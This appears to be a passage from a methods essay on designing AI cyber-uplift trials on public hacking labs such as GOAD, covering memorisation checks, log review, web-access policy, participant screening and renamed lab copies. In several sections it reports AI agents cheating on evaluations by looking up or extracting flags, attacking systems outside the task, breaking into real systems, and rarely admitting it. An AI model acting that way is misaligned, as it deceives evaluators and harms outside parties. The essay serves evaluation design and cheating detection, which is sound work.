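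Finally, a model may remember a route without remembering any names or passwords. It may have learned from several walkthroughs that the way into GOAD's second forest runs through a database server, and still fail every question about accounts. Some questions should therefore ask what an attacker should try next at a given point, and the test should include the same questions about the invented labs.

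A model's success on these questions doesn't show how much its memory of the lab would affect a trial. Novices may never ask the question that gets the model to give the password, or may ignore the answer. A designer can use the check to learn that the trial is at risk, but not to estimate the *r* needed to correct the result.

### Searching the logs for unexplained actions

If a log shows a successful login with a password that appears nowhere earlier in the log, whoever logged in must have guessed or remembered it. The same is true of account names, file locations and the addresses of machines that no scan has found.

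On a public lab, a script can do much of the searching. It can take the accounts and passwords from the configuration files and record when each one first appears in text the model received, such as the prompt, command output or a participant's message, and when it first appears in text the model wrote. A person then reads every case in which the model wrote an item before receiving it.

This is harder in an uplift trial, because a participant relays information between the model and the network. Participants may read something on screen and not pass it on, or they may paraphrase it. The researchers therefore need a record of the participant's session as well as the chat. They should also search the control arm's sessions for passwords that the network hadn't yet revealed. A control participant who types one has probably seen a walkthrough or used the lab before, which biases the measured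 uplift downwards.

Happe and Cito applied this check to GOAD in 2025, in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. In six runs of up to two hours each, the agent took over at least one account per run and five different accounts in total. They expected that a model familiar with GOAD would take a shortcut by logging in with a well-known password. They searched the logs for this kind of "non-causal attack flow" and found none.

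The agent's failures in those logs are at least as strong evidence against memorisation as the missing shortcuts. It found a note to Arya containing the word "Needle", but did not add the word to its list of possible passwords. It also spent a long time trying to crack a service account's strong password, and it never managed to decrypt a password stored in a script. A model that remembered GOAD's configuration files would not have needed to struggle with any of these. Memorised passwords therefore probably contributed little to the result for o1 and GPT-4o.

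However, the design ruled out one of the most likely signs of recall, which is the agent using a username before it has found it. Happe and Cito gave the agent a list of possible usernames at the start, to represent what an attacker might find out about a company's staff. They modelled it on a GOAD walkthrough, whose author had compiled a similar list from an online film database. The list also revealed the *Game of Thrones* theme, which might have helped the models recognise the lab. Designers who want to run this check should let the model find the usernames on the network, or at least write a list that does not come from a walkthrough.

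A person has to read whatever the script finds, because a strict search will also flag themed passwords that a model could have guessed. Nothing on the network had revealed "WinterIsComing", for example, but it is an obvious guess for anyone who has noticed the theme. The penetration testers with whom Happe and Cito discussed the guesses thought that inventing such passwords was a valuable skill. The best clue to whether a model is guessing or remembering is its success rate. Most guesses will be wrong, so a model that gets three unusual passwords right at the first attempt is probably remembering them.

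### Remembered routes

Searching the log for unexplained actions can catch a model using a secret it remembers, but it generally misses a model that remembers which steps to take. Suppose a model recalls from a walkthrough that a particular account on GOAD has a weak setting and a password that appears in a common word list. It scans the network, lists the accounts, requests the vulnerable account's login data, cracks the password and logs in. Every action follows from something already in the log, so the run passes, even though the model may have picked that account out of dozens because it remembered the walkthrough.

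Comparing a model's choices on the lab with its choices on a renamed copy is a better test than looking for runs with suspiciously few wrong turns. Such runs can suggest prior knowledge, since an attacker who faced five decisions, each with four equally promising leads and only one right one, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly throughout. But real leads are not equally promising, and an expert would also take few wrong turns. Counting wrong turns is even less informative on GOAD, because the lab has so many planted weaknesses that most leads help the attacker advance.

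*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, from August 2026, describes a more elaborate version of the log search with the same blind spot. Its system, CTF-Abacus, reconstructs each attempt at a CTF challenge step by step. It records where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had already attacked the target. Two language models judge each attempt separately, and people settle the cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. When security researchers rejudged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of those classed as genuine solves.

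The researchers applied this method to 1,056 flags that six models recovered from four public benchmarks. An attack visible in the log supported 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, people confirmed that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had no such support, usually because the challenge exposed the flag directly (151 cases). Models recalled the flag or looked it up in 17 cases, or 1.6% of all the flags.

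The 1.6% is a minimum, because an agent that remembered which weakness to attack and then attacked it would be counted as having genuinely solved the challenge. The figure also comes from short challenges, where the secret is one string that the model has either memorized or not. On a network, many more partial memories could save an attacker time.

The study also tested a simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags with an attack behind them and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell the two apart. The same command can be ordinary analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before. Researchers who use this check should plan to have people read the logs in order.

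### GOAD in 2026

Happe and Cito's newer results on GOAD are far stronger. In *Cochise*, they gave a revised version of their agent, only 630 lines of code, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In five runs each, both models took control of at least one of the three domains every time and all three domains three times. Gemini compromised about 16 accounts per hour and Claude about 38, while the 2025 agent averaged fewer than two per two-hour run. The account figures exaggerate the improvement somewhat, since an attacker who controls a domain controller can extract every account on it at once. Even so, the 2025 agent compromised only five different accounts across its six runs.

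*Cochise* does not report repeating the search for non-causal attack flows. The clean result from 2025 therefore applies only to o1 and GPT-4o, and is not evidence that the 2026 models were unfamiliar with GOAD. The newer models had more opportunity to learn about the lab, because the walkthroughs had been public for longer and the logs of the 2025 runs had since appeared.

The improvement probably comes mainly from better general ability. Models have become much better at hacking other targets too, and Happe and Cito describe the progress as "especially concerning". But the results cannot show how much of the gain came from ability rather than memory. Happe and Cito have released logs of GOAD runs, so other researchers could repeat the search without building the lab. This would be useful and take little effort, though it would still miss remembered routes.

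A related result from the October 2026 paper *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* points weakly the other way. Claude models working without the author's tool covered only 21% to 54% of the attack paths, even though the prompt told them that the target was GOAD. Whatever they remembered was not enough to take them through most of the lab. However, the author was testing his own tool against this baseline, so he had no particular incentive to get the most out of the models without it.

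### Comparing published and unpublished challenges

The fourth check compares how often a model solves challenges with published solutions and equally difficult challenges without them. If published solutions help the model, it should do better on the first group. Because the check counts only successes, nobody has to interpret logs, and it can detect remembered routes as well as remembered passwords. The hard part is making sure the two groups are equally difficult, as two studies with opposite results show.

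*CTFusion* tested three models, each with two different agent programs, on 180 older public challenges and in five live competitions in the summer of 2025, when no solutions to the live challenges existed. All six combinations did better on the public benchmark, where average success was 14.4%, than in the live competitions, where it was 6.3%. By contrast, the 17 models in *AICrypto* did worse on cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on those without. Adding up the counts in its appendix gives average success rates of 27% with solutions online and 42% without.

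| | *CTFusion* | *AICrypto* |
|---|---|---|
| Published group | 180 challenges from 2017 to 2023 | 85 challenges with an official solution online |
| Comparison group | 176 challenges from five live competitions in 2025 | 65 challenges with no official solution online |
| Average success, published group | 14.4% | 27% |
| Average success, comparison group | 6.3% | 42% |
| Difficulty | Live competitions rated somewhat harder | Groups not matched |
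| Main rival explanation | The published challenges are also older | The published challenges may simply be harder |

Both studies have weaknesses more serious than sample size. The percentages in *CTFusion* suggest that its live figure is based on 176 challenges. Even if we treat each average as a single agent's result, the gap of about eight points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. But all six combinations attempted the same challenges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. The live challenges also came from only five competitions, so one or two unusually hard competitions could have lowered the average considerably.

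Difficulty could explain part of that gap. The researchers compared the two groups using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, assigns based on participation, placements and votes. The average weight was 31.6 for the competitions behind the benchmark and 39.6 for the live ones, so the live competitions were about a quarter harder by this crude measure. But three of the five live competitions had weights just under 25, below the benchmark's average, so it would be fairer to compare the benchmark with those three alone. The share of human teams that solved each challenge would be an even better measure, because a weight describes a whole competition and an easy competition can contain some very hard challenges.

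Age is a harder problem because this design can't separate it from publication. Every public challenge dates from 2023 or earlier, and every live one from 2025. Older challenges may use techniques that textbooks and courses have since covered well. A model would then do better on them because it knows the techniques, even if it had never seen a solution. The researchers call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right.

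The *AICrypto* result is harder to explain by contamination of any kind. A published solution shouldn't make a challenge more difficult for a model, so the 15-point deficit must come mostly from other differences between the groups. Perhaps the organisers who publish official solutions also set harder problems. Such differences could easily hide some benefit from the solutions. If the models would have solved only 20% of the first group without exposure, the solutions would have added seven points, and the table would look the same.

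The comparison group may also be contaminated, because *AICrypto* counted only official solutions and players often post their own write-ups after a competition. The age of the challenges also matters, in the opposite way from *CTFusion*. Of the 150 challenges, 102 date from 2024 or later, so for some models, many of the official solutions may have appeared after the knowledge cutoff. Those challenges would count as published even though the model could not have learned their solutions in training.

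*AICrypto* also could not have detected a modest benefit for any one model. With groups of 85 and 65 and success rates around 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 15 points either way. Its conclusion that contamination "has not meaningfully inflated model performance" is therefore too strong. The data rule out a large benefit only if the two groups were about equally difficult, and the results suggest they were not.

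Neither study shows how much a published solution helps. *CTFusion* and *AICrypto* are each consistent with a substantial effect or with none, depending on how much of the gap comes from age and difficulty. A designer should be wary of citing either one alone as evidence that public labs are or are not a problem.

### Using cutoff dates to separate difficulty from exposure

A better comparison tests two models with different knowledge cutoffs on the same challenges. Suppose one model's cutoff is the end of 2023 and the other's is the end of 2025. Both attempt challenges from 2026, whose solutions neither could have learned in training, and challenges whose solutions appeared in 2024, which only the newer model could have learned.

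| Invented example | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions published in 2024 | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Solutions published in 2026 | 15% | 30% | 15 points |

The newer model's 15-point gain on the 2026 challenges is a reasonable estimate of its improvement in general ability. Its gain is ten points larger on the 2024 challenges, whose solutions it could have seen, and that difference is the estimated effect of exposure. The 2026 challenges are harder, but this doesn't matter because each model faces the same ones.

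This comparison works only if better general ability would have raised success by the same amount on both sets. That is less likely if one set is so easy that the newer model solves nearly all of it, or so hard that both models solve almost none. With 100 challenges in each set, the margin of error on the ten points would be about 17 points either way if each result were independent. Using many more challenges and repeating the comparison with several pairs of models would help.

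The same idea could work within GOAD, since the repository's history dates each addition. A researcher could compare an older and a newer model on weaknesses that the maintainer added before and after their training cutoffs. This would be a weak test, because the maintainer has added far fewer weaknesses than a benchmark has challenges, but it would at least use the same lab as the trial.

### Whether any public lab can pass

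Some researchers doubt that any check can rule out a model's prior knowledge of a public lab. In September 2026, Lovelace and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared two versions of PentestGPT, an AI system for penetration testing, on three public practice machines. The newer version, which used Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three in every valid trial. On two of the machines, the researchers scored progress against 14-step lists compiled from at least two independent walkthroughs, and they required direct evidence in the log for each step. They still concluded that they could not tell with their method whether the model had worked out a step or recalled it, and that "no public target can remove this threat".

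The researchers' own runs offer weak evidence both for and against memorisation. On a machine called Bob, all six trials gained access through the same page but took different routes to full control, and in one the model tried a wrong idea and abandoned it. A model replaying a single memorised solution would probably vary less. But in three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5, the system never gained access to Enigma, a Hack The Box machine that was still active and so had no permitted write-ups. Contamination could explain this difference, but so could Enigma's much longer attack chain or the change of model and settings. The researchers attribute the failure to poor planning, since the system kept investigating the same two services and rarely tried to exploit anything.

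Lovelace and colleagues are right that a public target can't be cleared completely. A model that remembers the route, answers questions about the lab badly and carries out every step properly would pass the second and third checks, and the fourth can only compare averages across many challenges. Still, recall is unlikely to have changed the result much if the lab appeared after the model's training cutoff, or if the logs are full of failures that a single remembered detail would have prevented. That may be good enough for a pilot study or for comparing two ways of training participants. For a claim that a model raises an attacker's chances by a particular amount, it isn't enough, and their recommendation of a custom target with no public walkthrough is sound.

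## Preventing lookups and accounting for participants' past practice

A published solution can also enter a trial through web lookups or participants' earlier practice on the lab. Designers have more control over these two routes than over the model's recall, because they decide which sites the trial's computers can reach and whom to recruit.

### How often models look up solutions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, including logs from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from past competitions. Hamin and Edelman reported in November 2025 that in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, the model had solved the challenge by finding a flag or walkthrough online. CAISI identified three cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5 and one involving o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded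 a write-up, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted the match. CAISI staff acknowledge in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that no rule had prohibited the models from looking up solutions.

A later audit of Cybench found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had used public write-ups. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. If models solved one challenge in five, 0.3% of logs would be 1.5% of successes. The share of successes is more useful for an uplift trial, because only successes count towards each arm's success rate.

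Lookups are far more common when an agent is built to search. The rise in solve rate from 12.59% to 24.07% mentioned earlier came from an agent in *CTFusion* that began every challenge with a web search, which the researchers defend as realistic because human players usually do the same. In the logs, they counted 71 attempts to use an existing solution, 63 by copying a flag and 8 by following a write-up. The two percentages fit 68 and 130 solves out of 540 (three models on 180 challenges), so lookups could account for all 62 extra solves, although some may have come from legitimate research.

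*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat on the institute's cyber tasks. It shows the rates only in charts, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers for the five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates cover every kind of prohibited shortcut, not just lookups, including attacks on systems outside the task and attempts to extract the answer from the testing software. They count attempts whether or not they worked. AISI reviews its logs by hand and believes that no model has cheated successfully in the results it publishes.

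All these figures describe AI systems working alone, so none is an estimate of *r* for a novice with a chatbot. The designer should still expect lookups unless something prevents them.

### Choosing a web policy

A trial can give participants no web access, open web access, filtered web access or an offline copy of reference material. The table assumes that the target is a public lab and that both arms have the same access apart from the model.

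| Policy | Control arm | AI arm | Realism | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No web | Own knowledge and installed manuals | The same, plus the model | Low | Upward, from recall |
| Open web | Can find walkthroughs | Can find them directly or through the model | High, except that real targets have no walkthrough | Either way, often downward |
| Filtered web | Permitted sites only | The same, if the filter covers the model's searches | Fairly high | Upward from recall, plus the effect of anything the filter misses |
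| Saved copy | A fixed collection of documents | The same, plus the model | Depends on the collection | Upward, from recall |

Banning web access is the easiest policy to enforce, but it denies the control arm documentation that any attacker could look up. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, avoided this problem by allowing web access in both conditions and an AI assistant in only one. Open web access is probably the right choice on a private range, which has no walkthrough to find, but on GOAD it lets participants in both arms look up the answers.

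Even a trial that allows open web access has to block AI tools for the control arm. Hong and colleagues did this in their biology trial with firewalls on the devices and the network, which also blocked AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging apps to ask for help. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

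Open internet access is also risky when the model can run commands. AISI gave agents internet access during its own cyber tests, and they carried out malicious activity on GitHub. Staff then had to notify the affected users and work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It is safer for participants to browse on one computer and for them or the model to attack the range from another that has no internet access.

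A filter can block known solutions or permit only approved sites. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. With GOAD, though, a blocklist would have to cover every copy of the repository and every third-party guide. A search engine might also show a password in the excerpt under a result, so participants could read it without opening the page. GitHub is especially hard to filter because it hosts both the lab and many of the tools that participants legitimately need, and a filter that checks only the site's name can't block the lab without blocking the tools.

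CAISI now permits only package installation and specific approved domains in its cyber evaluations. It based this policy on models' past legitimate internet use, which was mostly installing software and sometimes reading documentation or "cheat sheets". The policy is sensible, but package installation can also leak answers. In one *CTFusion* run, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contained the flags, and read the answer from it. The designer should therefore keep a local store of approved packages instead of opening a whole public package index.

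A saved copy of web pages prevents lookups most reliably, provided that someone has searched it for the lab's names and passwords, but the designer then decides what participants will find. A collection with exactly the right guide for each stage of the attack could shrink the uplift, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of the paper they supplied, and one with too little would handicap the control arm. To choose the documents, the designer could have a few pilot participants attack a different, unpublished network with ordinary web access, then save the pages they open and remove any that mention the lab. The model should be able to search the same collection.

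For a public lab, a saved copy is usually the best of the four options, but only if the recall checks have found little. Like a walkthrough ban that everyone obeys, it removes the control arm's access to the solution but doesn't remove anything the model has memorized.

### Searches outside the trial's filter

Many commercial models have a built-in search tool, which a filter on the trial's network may not block. The participant's question goes to the model's provider, whose servers run the search and return the results with the answer. The filter detects only a connection to the provider, which the trial has to allow.

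Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* documents this split in one desktop app. The inference provider runs web searches, while the local list of permitted sites applies to the tool that fetches a particular page. A designer who tested only the fetch tool would wrongly conclude that the filter worked. In a trial on GOAD, the AI arm could then use the model to get the walkthrough while the filter kept it from the control arm, so *r* would rise and *s* would stay near zero.

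The simplest remedy is to switch off the built-in search. If the trial needs search, Anthropic lets developers limit its search tool to chosen domains or block specific ones, and other providers may have similar settings. The trial's software can also log the searches, since each call and its result appear in the model's response, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. Before using a consumer app, the designer should check that it can both restrict and record searches.

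Before each session, a member of staff should also check that the restrictions on lookups work, by trying to open a known walkthrough from the participant's browser and from the attack machine, and by asking the model to find it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment and broke into real systems.

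The range itself can also reveal the solution. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file it had accidentally left accessible. When Sperisen and colleagues used AI agents to retest the challenges from RAND's trial, one model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target. Each participant should therefore start with a freshly built range, with no files, accounts or open sessions left by the previous person.

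### Finding out who has practised on the lab

Cyber trials tend to recruit people who practise on GOAD, and screening by general skill won't identify them. In the questionnaire from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, people rate their hacking skills from beginner to expert and say where they learned them. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Neither approach would identify a beginner who spent the previous weekend following a GOAD walkthrough.

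The screening form should name specific labs, perhaps about ten including GOAD, and ask participants whether they have heard of each one, read or watched a solution, attempted it or finished it, and how recently. A long list hides which lab is the target, so participants can't study it before the trial. Including one or two invented names will identify people who claim to know labs they don't. Participants should complete the form before researchers assign them to trial arms.

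Some people will have used GOAD in a course without learning its name, so the designer should ask again after the task. Yu and colleagues checked whether their model knew the test network by giving it the scenario's exact name and the entry address, then asking six questions about details they had withheld. The model answered none correctly. The designer can test participants in a similar way by showing them the list of host names and asking whether they had seen it before that day, and where. Participants can then answer a few questions about parts of the lab they never reached. If they know the password to a machine they never touched, they probably learned it elsewhere.

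The question about past practice should ask what participants knew before the trial began, because the trial itself can make people recognise the lab. Participants may learn from the model's output that the lab is GOAD, and those who get further see more of the network and so have more chances to recognise it. If the researchers excluded everyone who recognised the lab, they could remove more people from the AI arm, and a larger share of the successful participants from both arms. The main comparison of exposed and unexposed participants should use answers collected before randomisation, which neither the model nor the participants' progress could have influenced.

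Participants may hide past practice or a forbidden lookup if they expect to lose their payment. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" period after the study, when participants could admit to violations without penalty. They also suggested staggered schedules and dispersed recruitment to keep the study arms apart. Separation matters when participants share a single range, because someone who finishes on Monday can describe the route to someone who starts on Tuesday.

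A designer should not let people attack the same range twice, once with the model and once without, because the first attempt would be practice for the second. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, each participant worked on four different problems, two with AI and two without.

### Randomisation and past practice

Randomisation balances past practice between the arms on average, but one trial can be unlucky. Suppose 20 of 80 participants have practised on the lab, and the researchers put 40 people at random in each arm. There is about a one in five chance that the practised participants will split 13 to 7 or more unevenly. If everyone who has practised finishes the range, and the others succeed 25% of the time with the model and 10% without it, the expected results are:

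| Practised participants | AI arm | Control arm | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in AI arm, 7 in control arm | 49% | 26% | 24 points |
| 10 in each arm | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| 7 in AI arm, 13 in control arm | 38% | 39% | −1 point |

Designers can prevent uneven splits between arms by randomising separately within groups. Yu and colleagues sorted the penetration testers into four experience levels using résumés and project records, paired people with similar backgrounds, and chose at random which member of each pair got the model. Each arm ended up with 3, 10, 6 and 1 people at the four levels. A trial on a public lab should also group participants by past practice on that lab. With few participants, it can probably support no more than two experience levels and a yes-or-no answer about practice.

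However, even the perfectly balanced trial in the table measures an uplift of 11 points, when the uplift for people who haven't practised is 15. The ten practised people in each arm, a quarter of that arm, already know the answer and finish with or without the model. Their uplift is zero, which lowers the average. Randomisation makes the arms comparable but doesn't correct this, and recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but still too low.

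If there are enough volunteers, the cleanest solution is to exclude anyone with past practice before assigning participants to arms. However, these people may also be the most skilled, so excluding them may make the results less informative about skilled attackers. Otherwise, the researchers should report the uplift with and without exposed participants, and say in advance which result is the main one. On a public lab, the main result should usually be the one without them, since it is closer to *a* − *c*.

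Results at each experience level are also worth reporting. In the RAND trial, which had 157 participants, Aguirre and colleagues found an uplift of 18 points for novices on the easiest attack chain and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, an average across all participants would depend heavily on how many novices the researchers recruited.

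### Reviewing the logs for lookups

Researchers who decide what counts as a lookup after seeing the results can, without meaning to, pick the rule that gives the result they expected. They should write the rules and test them on pilot sessions before the trial, then apply the same procedure to both arms:

1. Save the screen recording, browser history, network traffic and commands from every session, along with every message to the model and every search the model ran.
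2. Search all of it automatically for the lab's names and passwords, the addresses of known solutions, and any connection to the outside that the web policy should have blocked.
3. Have two people independently classify each flagged event without knowing whether the participant succeeded, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
4. Check a random sample of sessions with no flags, and include some staged sessions with known lookups to see how many the search misses.

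The automatic search should be broad. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts relevant to its security incidents, and the agent missed a set from runs with internet access that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses.

AI reviewers can help with the next pass. The system described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) gives three models the log, the intended solution, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and people checked the cases that averaged at least 5 before CAISI reported them. Asking the model that took part in the trial whether it cheated is much less useful. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 left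 no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder.

The classification rules could look like this:

| What the log shows | Classification |
|---|---|
| A manual or technique guide with no details of the lab | Reference, not a lookup |
| A search for a solution that found nothing, or that the filter blocked | Attempted lookup |
| A solution to stages the participant had already completed | Lookup, stage unassisted |
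| A solution to a stage the participant had not yet completed | Lookup, stage assisted |
| A lab-specific detail with no visible source | Possible recall or past practice |
| A gap in the recording at the relevant moment | Unclear |

Mayfly's blog is the hardest case for GOAD, because each part teaches a general technique by using it on the lab. A participant who searches for help with delegation, without meaning to cheat, may land on a page that also reveals which account to attack. The rule should count this as a lookup, since the effect on the score doesn't depend on intent. It should also count a stage as assisted whenever the solution was on screen beforehand, because reviewers can see what a participant read but can't tell whether the participant would have thought of it anyway.

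For tests of AI systems alone, CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures. Neither approach works well as the main analysis of an uplift trial. If people in the control arm search more, discarding everyone who looked something up removes more people from that arm, and randomisation no longer ensures that the remaining groups are comparable.

Marking assisted successes as failures has a different problem, because some people who read a walkthrough would have succeeded without it. In the earlier invented trial where both arms use the web equally well, 25 of 40 people succeed in the AI arm and 22 of 40 in the control arm, although only 10 and 4 would have succeeded without a walkthrough. Suppose half of those 10 and half of those 4 also read the walkthrough. If the researchers mark every assisted success as a failure, 5 and 2 successes remain, and the measured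 uplift is 7.5 points, the same as before the correction and half the true uplift of 15 points.

The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned arms, including those who looked up solutions. The researchers should also report how many successes in each arm were aided by a lookup, and what the uplift is when those successes are counted as failures. They should calculate this corrected uplift twice, first treating unclear cases as aided and then as unaided. If both arms have many aided successes, agreement between the original and corrected results is not reassuring, and the researchers should repeat the trial on a range with no published solution.

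## Altering a public lab so that memorised details no longer fit

A designer who can't trust a public lab may be able to use an altered copy instead of building a new range. An altered copy is a public lab rebuilt with changed names, secrets or structure. It keeps the original's software and many of its planted weaknesses, so it takes less work than a new network. How much contamination it removes depends on what the designer changes. New passwords make memorised ones useless, but a model that has memorised the attack route can still follow it even if every name is new.

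### Five levels of alteration

Each level in the table includes the changes above it.

| Change | Knowledge it defeats | Knowledge that survives | Difficulty | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names and passwords | Logins, host names, web searches for either | Addresses, machine roles, the whole route | Nearly the same | Check every reference to an old name, and every planted weakness |
| New addresses and machine roles | Which machine to attack and where it is | Which accounts are weak, the order of techniques | Slightly different | Also check services and connections between machines |
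| Weaknesses moved to other accounts | Which account to attack at each step | The mix of techniques, often their order | Can change a lot | Also look for new shortcuts and dead ends |
| Routes added, removed or reordered | The remembered route | The kinds of weakness in the lab | Unknown until a pilot | Also attack every intended route |
| Network generated from scratch | Everything specific to the old lab | Patterns in the generator's output, if the generator is public | Unknown | The same as for a new range |

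Even the first level takes more than a search-and-replace, because a password can itself be the weakness. The hodor account uses its own name as its password, so its replacement needs to do the same. A long random password would remove that way into the lab. A password meant to be cracked with a word list needs a replacement from the same kind of list. GOAD also imitates active users with periodic network traffic, according to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*. Any attack that relies on this traffic will fail if the scripts that generate it still use the old logins.

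Names can also give hints. "Winterfell" doesn't reveal that the machine is a domain controller, so renaming it "DC2" would make the copy slightly easier.

Changing a machine's role can open a shortcut. If the designer moves a database from an ordinary server to a domain controller, anyone who takes over the database's host controls the whole domain and can skip the later steps. Moving a weakness to another account can also create a shortcut, or a dead end. A weak password on a helpdesk account may let an attacker advance, because helpdesk staff can reset other people's passwords. The same weakness on a trainee's account may give the attacker no way forward, while on an administrator's account it completes the attack at the first step. BloodHound, a program that maps accounts, machines and permissions in Active Directory, can reveal many of these problems, but not a route that depends on a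 password in a text file.

Changing the attack routes is the first level of alteration that defeats a remembered route, but it also means the lab's difficulty is no longer known. In *How to Run NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, Sunkavally (2025) disabled several of the easiest attacks on GOAD before testing an automated attack tool. Hosting the lab in Amazon's cloud alone removed one kind of attack, because some older Windows protocols don't work there. A designer who builds the original on a local computer and the copy in the cloud could therefore change the routes by accident.

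Removing one attack route may also achieve little. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* describes two parallel attack chains that lead to control of the same GOAD domain. The lab's published route diagrams are an incomplete checklist, because the maintainers keep adding weaknesses that the diagrams don't show.

### DreadGOAD and graph isomorphism

*DreadGOAD*, a free, heavily modified version of GOAD from the security company Dreadnode, automates the first level of alteration with a "variant generator". One command reads a lab's definition and writes a copy with random names but the same attack paths. The generator also works on the smaller GOAD variants and on Ninja Hacker Academy. Other commands check that the machines are running, that the domains trust each other as intended and that the planted weaknesses are present. These checks save a lot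 of work, but a weakness can have the right settings and still not be exploitable, so someone should also attack the copy before a trial.

Dreadnode released DreadGOAD together with Ares, a tool that evaluates AI attackers and defenders against each other, according to ThreatCluster's *New Open Source Tools Enhance AI Defense Against Cyber Threats*. The DreadGOAD README contains no results comparing how models perform on the original lab and on a renamed copy.

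Dreadnode describes the copies as "graph-isomorphic". A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a hacking lab, the nodes are accounts and machines, and a link means that an attacker who controls the first node can use it to get to the second. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired so that every link in either graph has a counterpart in the other. To preserve the attack paths, a lab copy must also match accounts with accounts, machines with machines, and each weakness with one of the same kind.

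The table shows an invented network with four nodes, an isomorphic copy, and a version with a different route.

| | Original | Isomorphic copy | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | anna, FILES, backup, DC | priya, ELM, svc7, OAK | priya, ELM, svc7, OAK |
| First link | anna can log in to FILES | priya can log in to ELM | priya can log in to ELM |
| Second link | FILES stores backup's password | ELM stores svc7's password | priya can reset svc7's password |
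| Third link | backup administers DC | svc7 administers OAK | svc7 administers OAK |

The first two networks match if anna pairs with priya, FILES with ELM, backup with svc7, and DC with OAK. The third can't match the original under any pairing, because priya has two outgoing links and no node in the original has more than one.

A model that has memorised the password for backup can't use it on the isomorphic copy, and a web search for "ELM" and "svc7" won't find a walkthrough. But a model that has memorised that the service account's password is on the file server will still go straight to ELM. On the third network, the same memory leads it to a server with nothing useful on it.

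A renamed copy of GOAD has the same limitation. GOAD's walkthroughs still match the copy in substance, though not in wording. In *Soft contamination*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study training data that matches a benchmark question in this way. They treat it as a source of "shallow generalization", meaning that a model may improve on tasks similar to its training material without improving as much at the wider skill.

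Renaming the machines could even increase the upward bias in an uplift trial, as a ban on walkthroughs can. Control participants can no longer find the walkthrough by searching for the machine names, but the model may still reproduce the route from its training data.

### Renaming and difficulty

Researchers can use an altered copy to measure recall only if it is about as hard as the original. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested how alterations affect difficulty by rewriting 16 short Python CTF challenges without changing the solutions. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, made 23 altered versions of each challenge and ran a reference solution to confirm that each could still be solved. Thirteen model configurations then attempted every version five times, giving 1,040 attempts at each kind of alteration.

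| Version | Success | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7% to 99.3% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% | 95.8% to 98.9% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% | 58.9% to 69.2% |
| New names and the same additions | 55.7% | 50.3% to 61.1% |
| Code scrambled with a separate program | 28.4% | 22.8% to 33.9% |

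Renaming made almost no difference to the models' success or to how much work they did. They ran 4,440 commands on the originals and 4,535 on the renamed versions, but 8,776 with the useless code added.

The large drops in the lower rows occurred because the altered challenges took longer, so they are not evidence of memorisation. In 97.9% of all failures, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The changes also left the flags the same, so a model that had memorised a flag and recognised the challenge could have submitted it for any version.

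The tiny effect of renaming isn't evidence against memorisation. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that earlier models solved reliably, so that success rates had room to fall. But a model that can easily solve a challenge without remembering the answer will score near 100% after renaming, whether or not it has memorised the original. To detect recall, a designer needs tasks that the model sometimes fails.

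### Testing a model on the original and on copies

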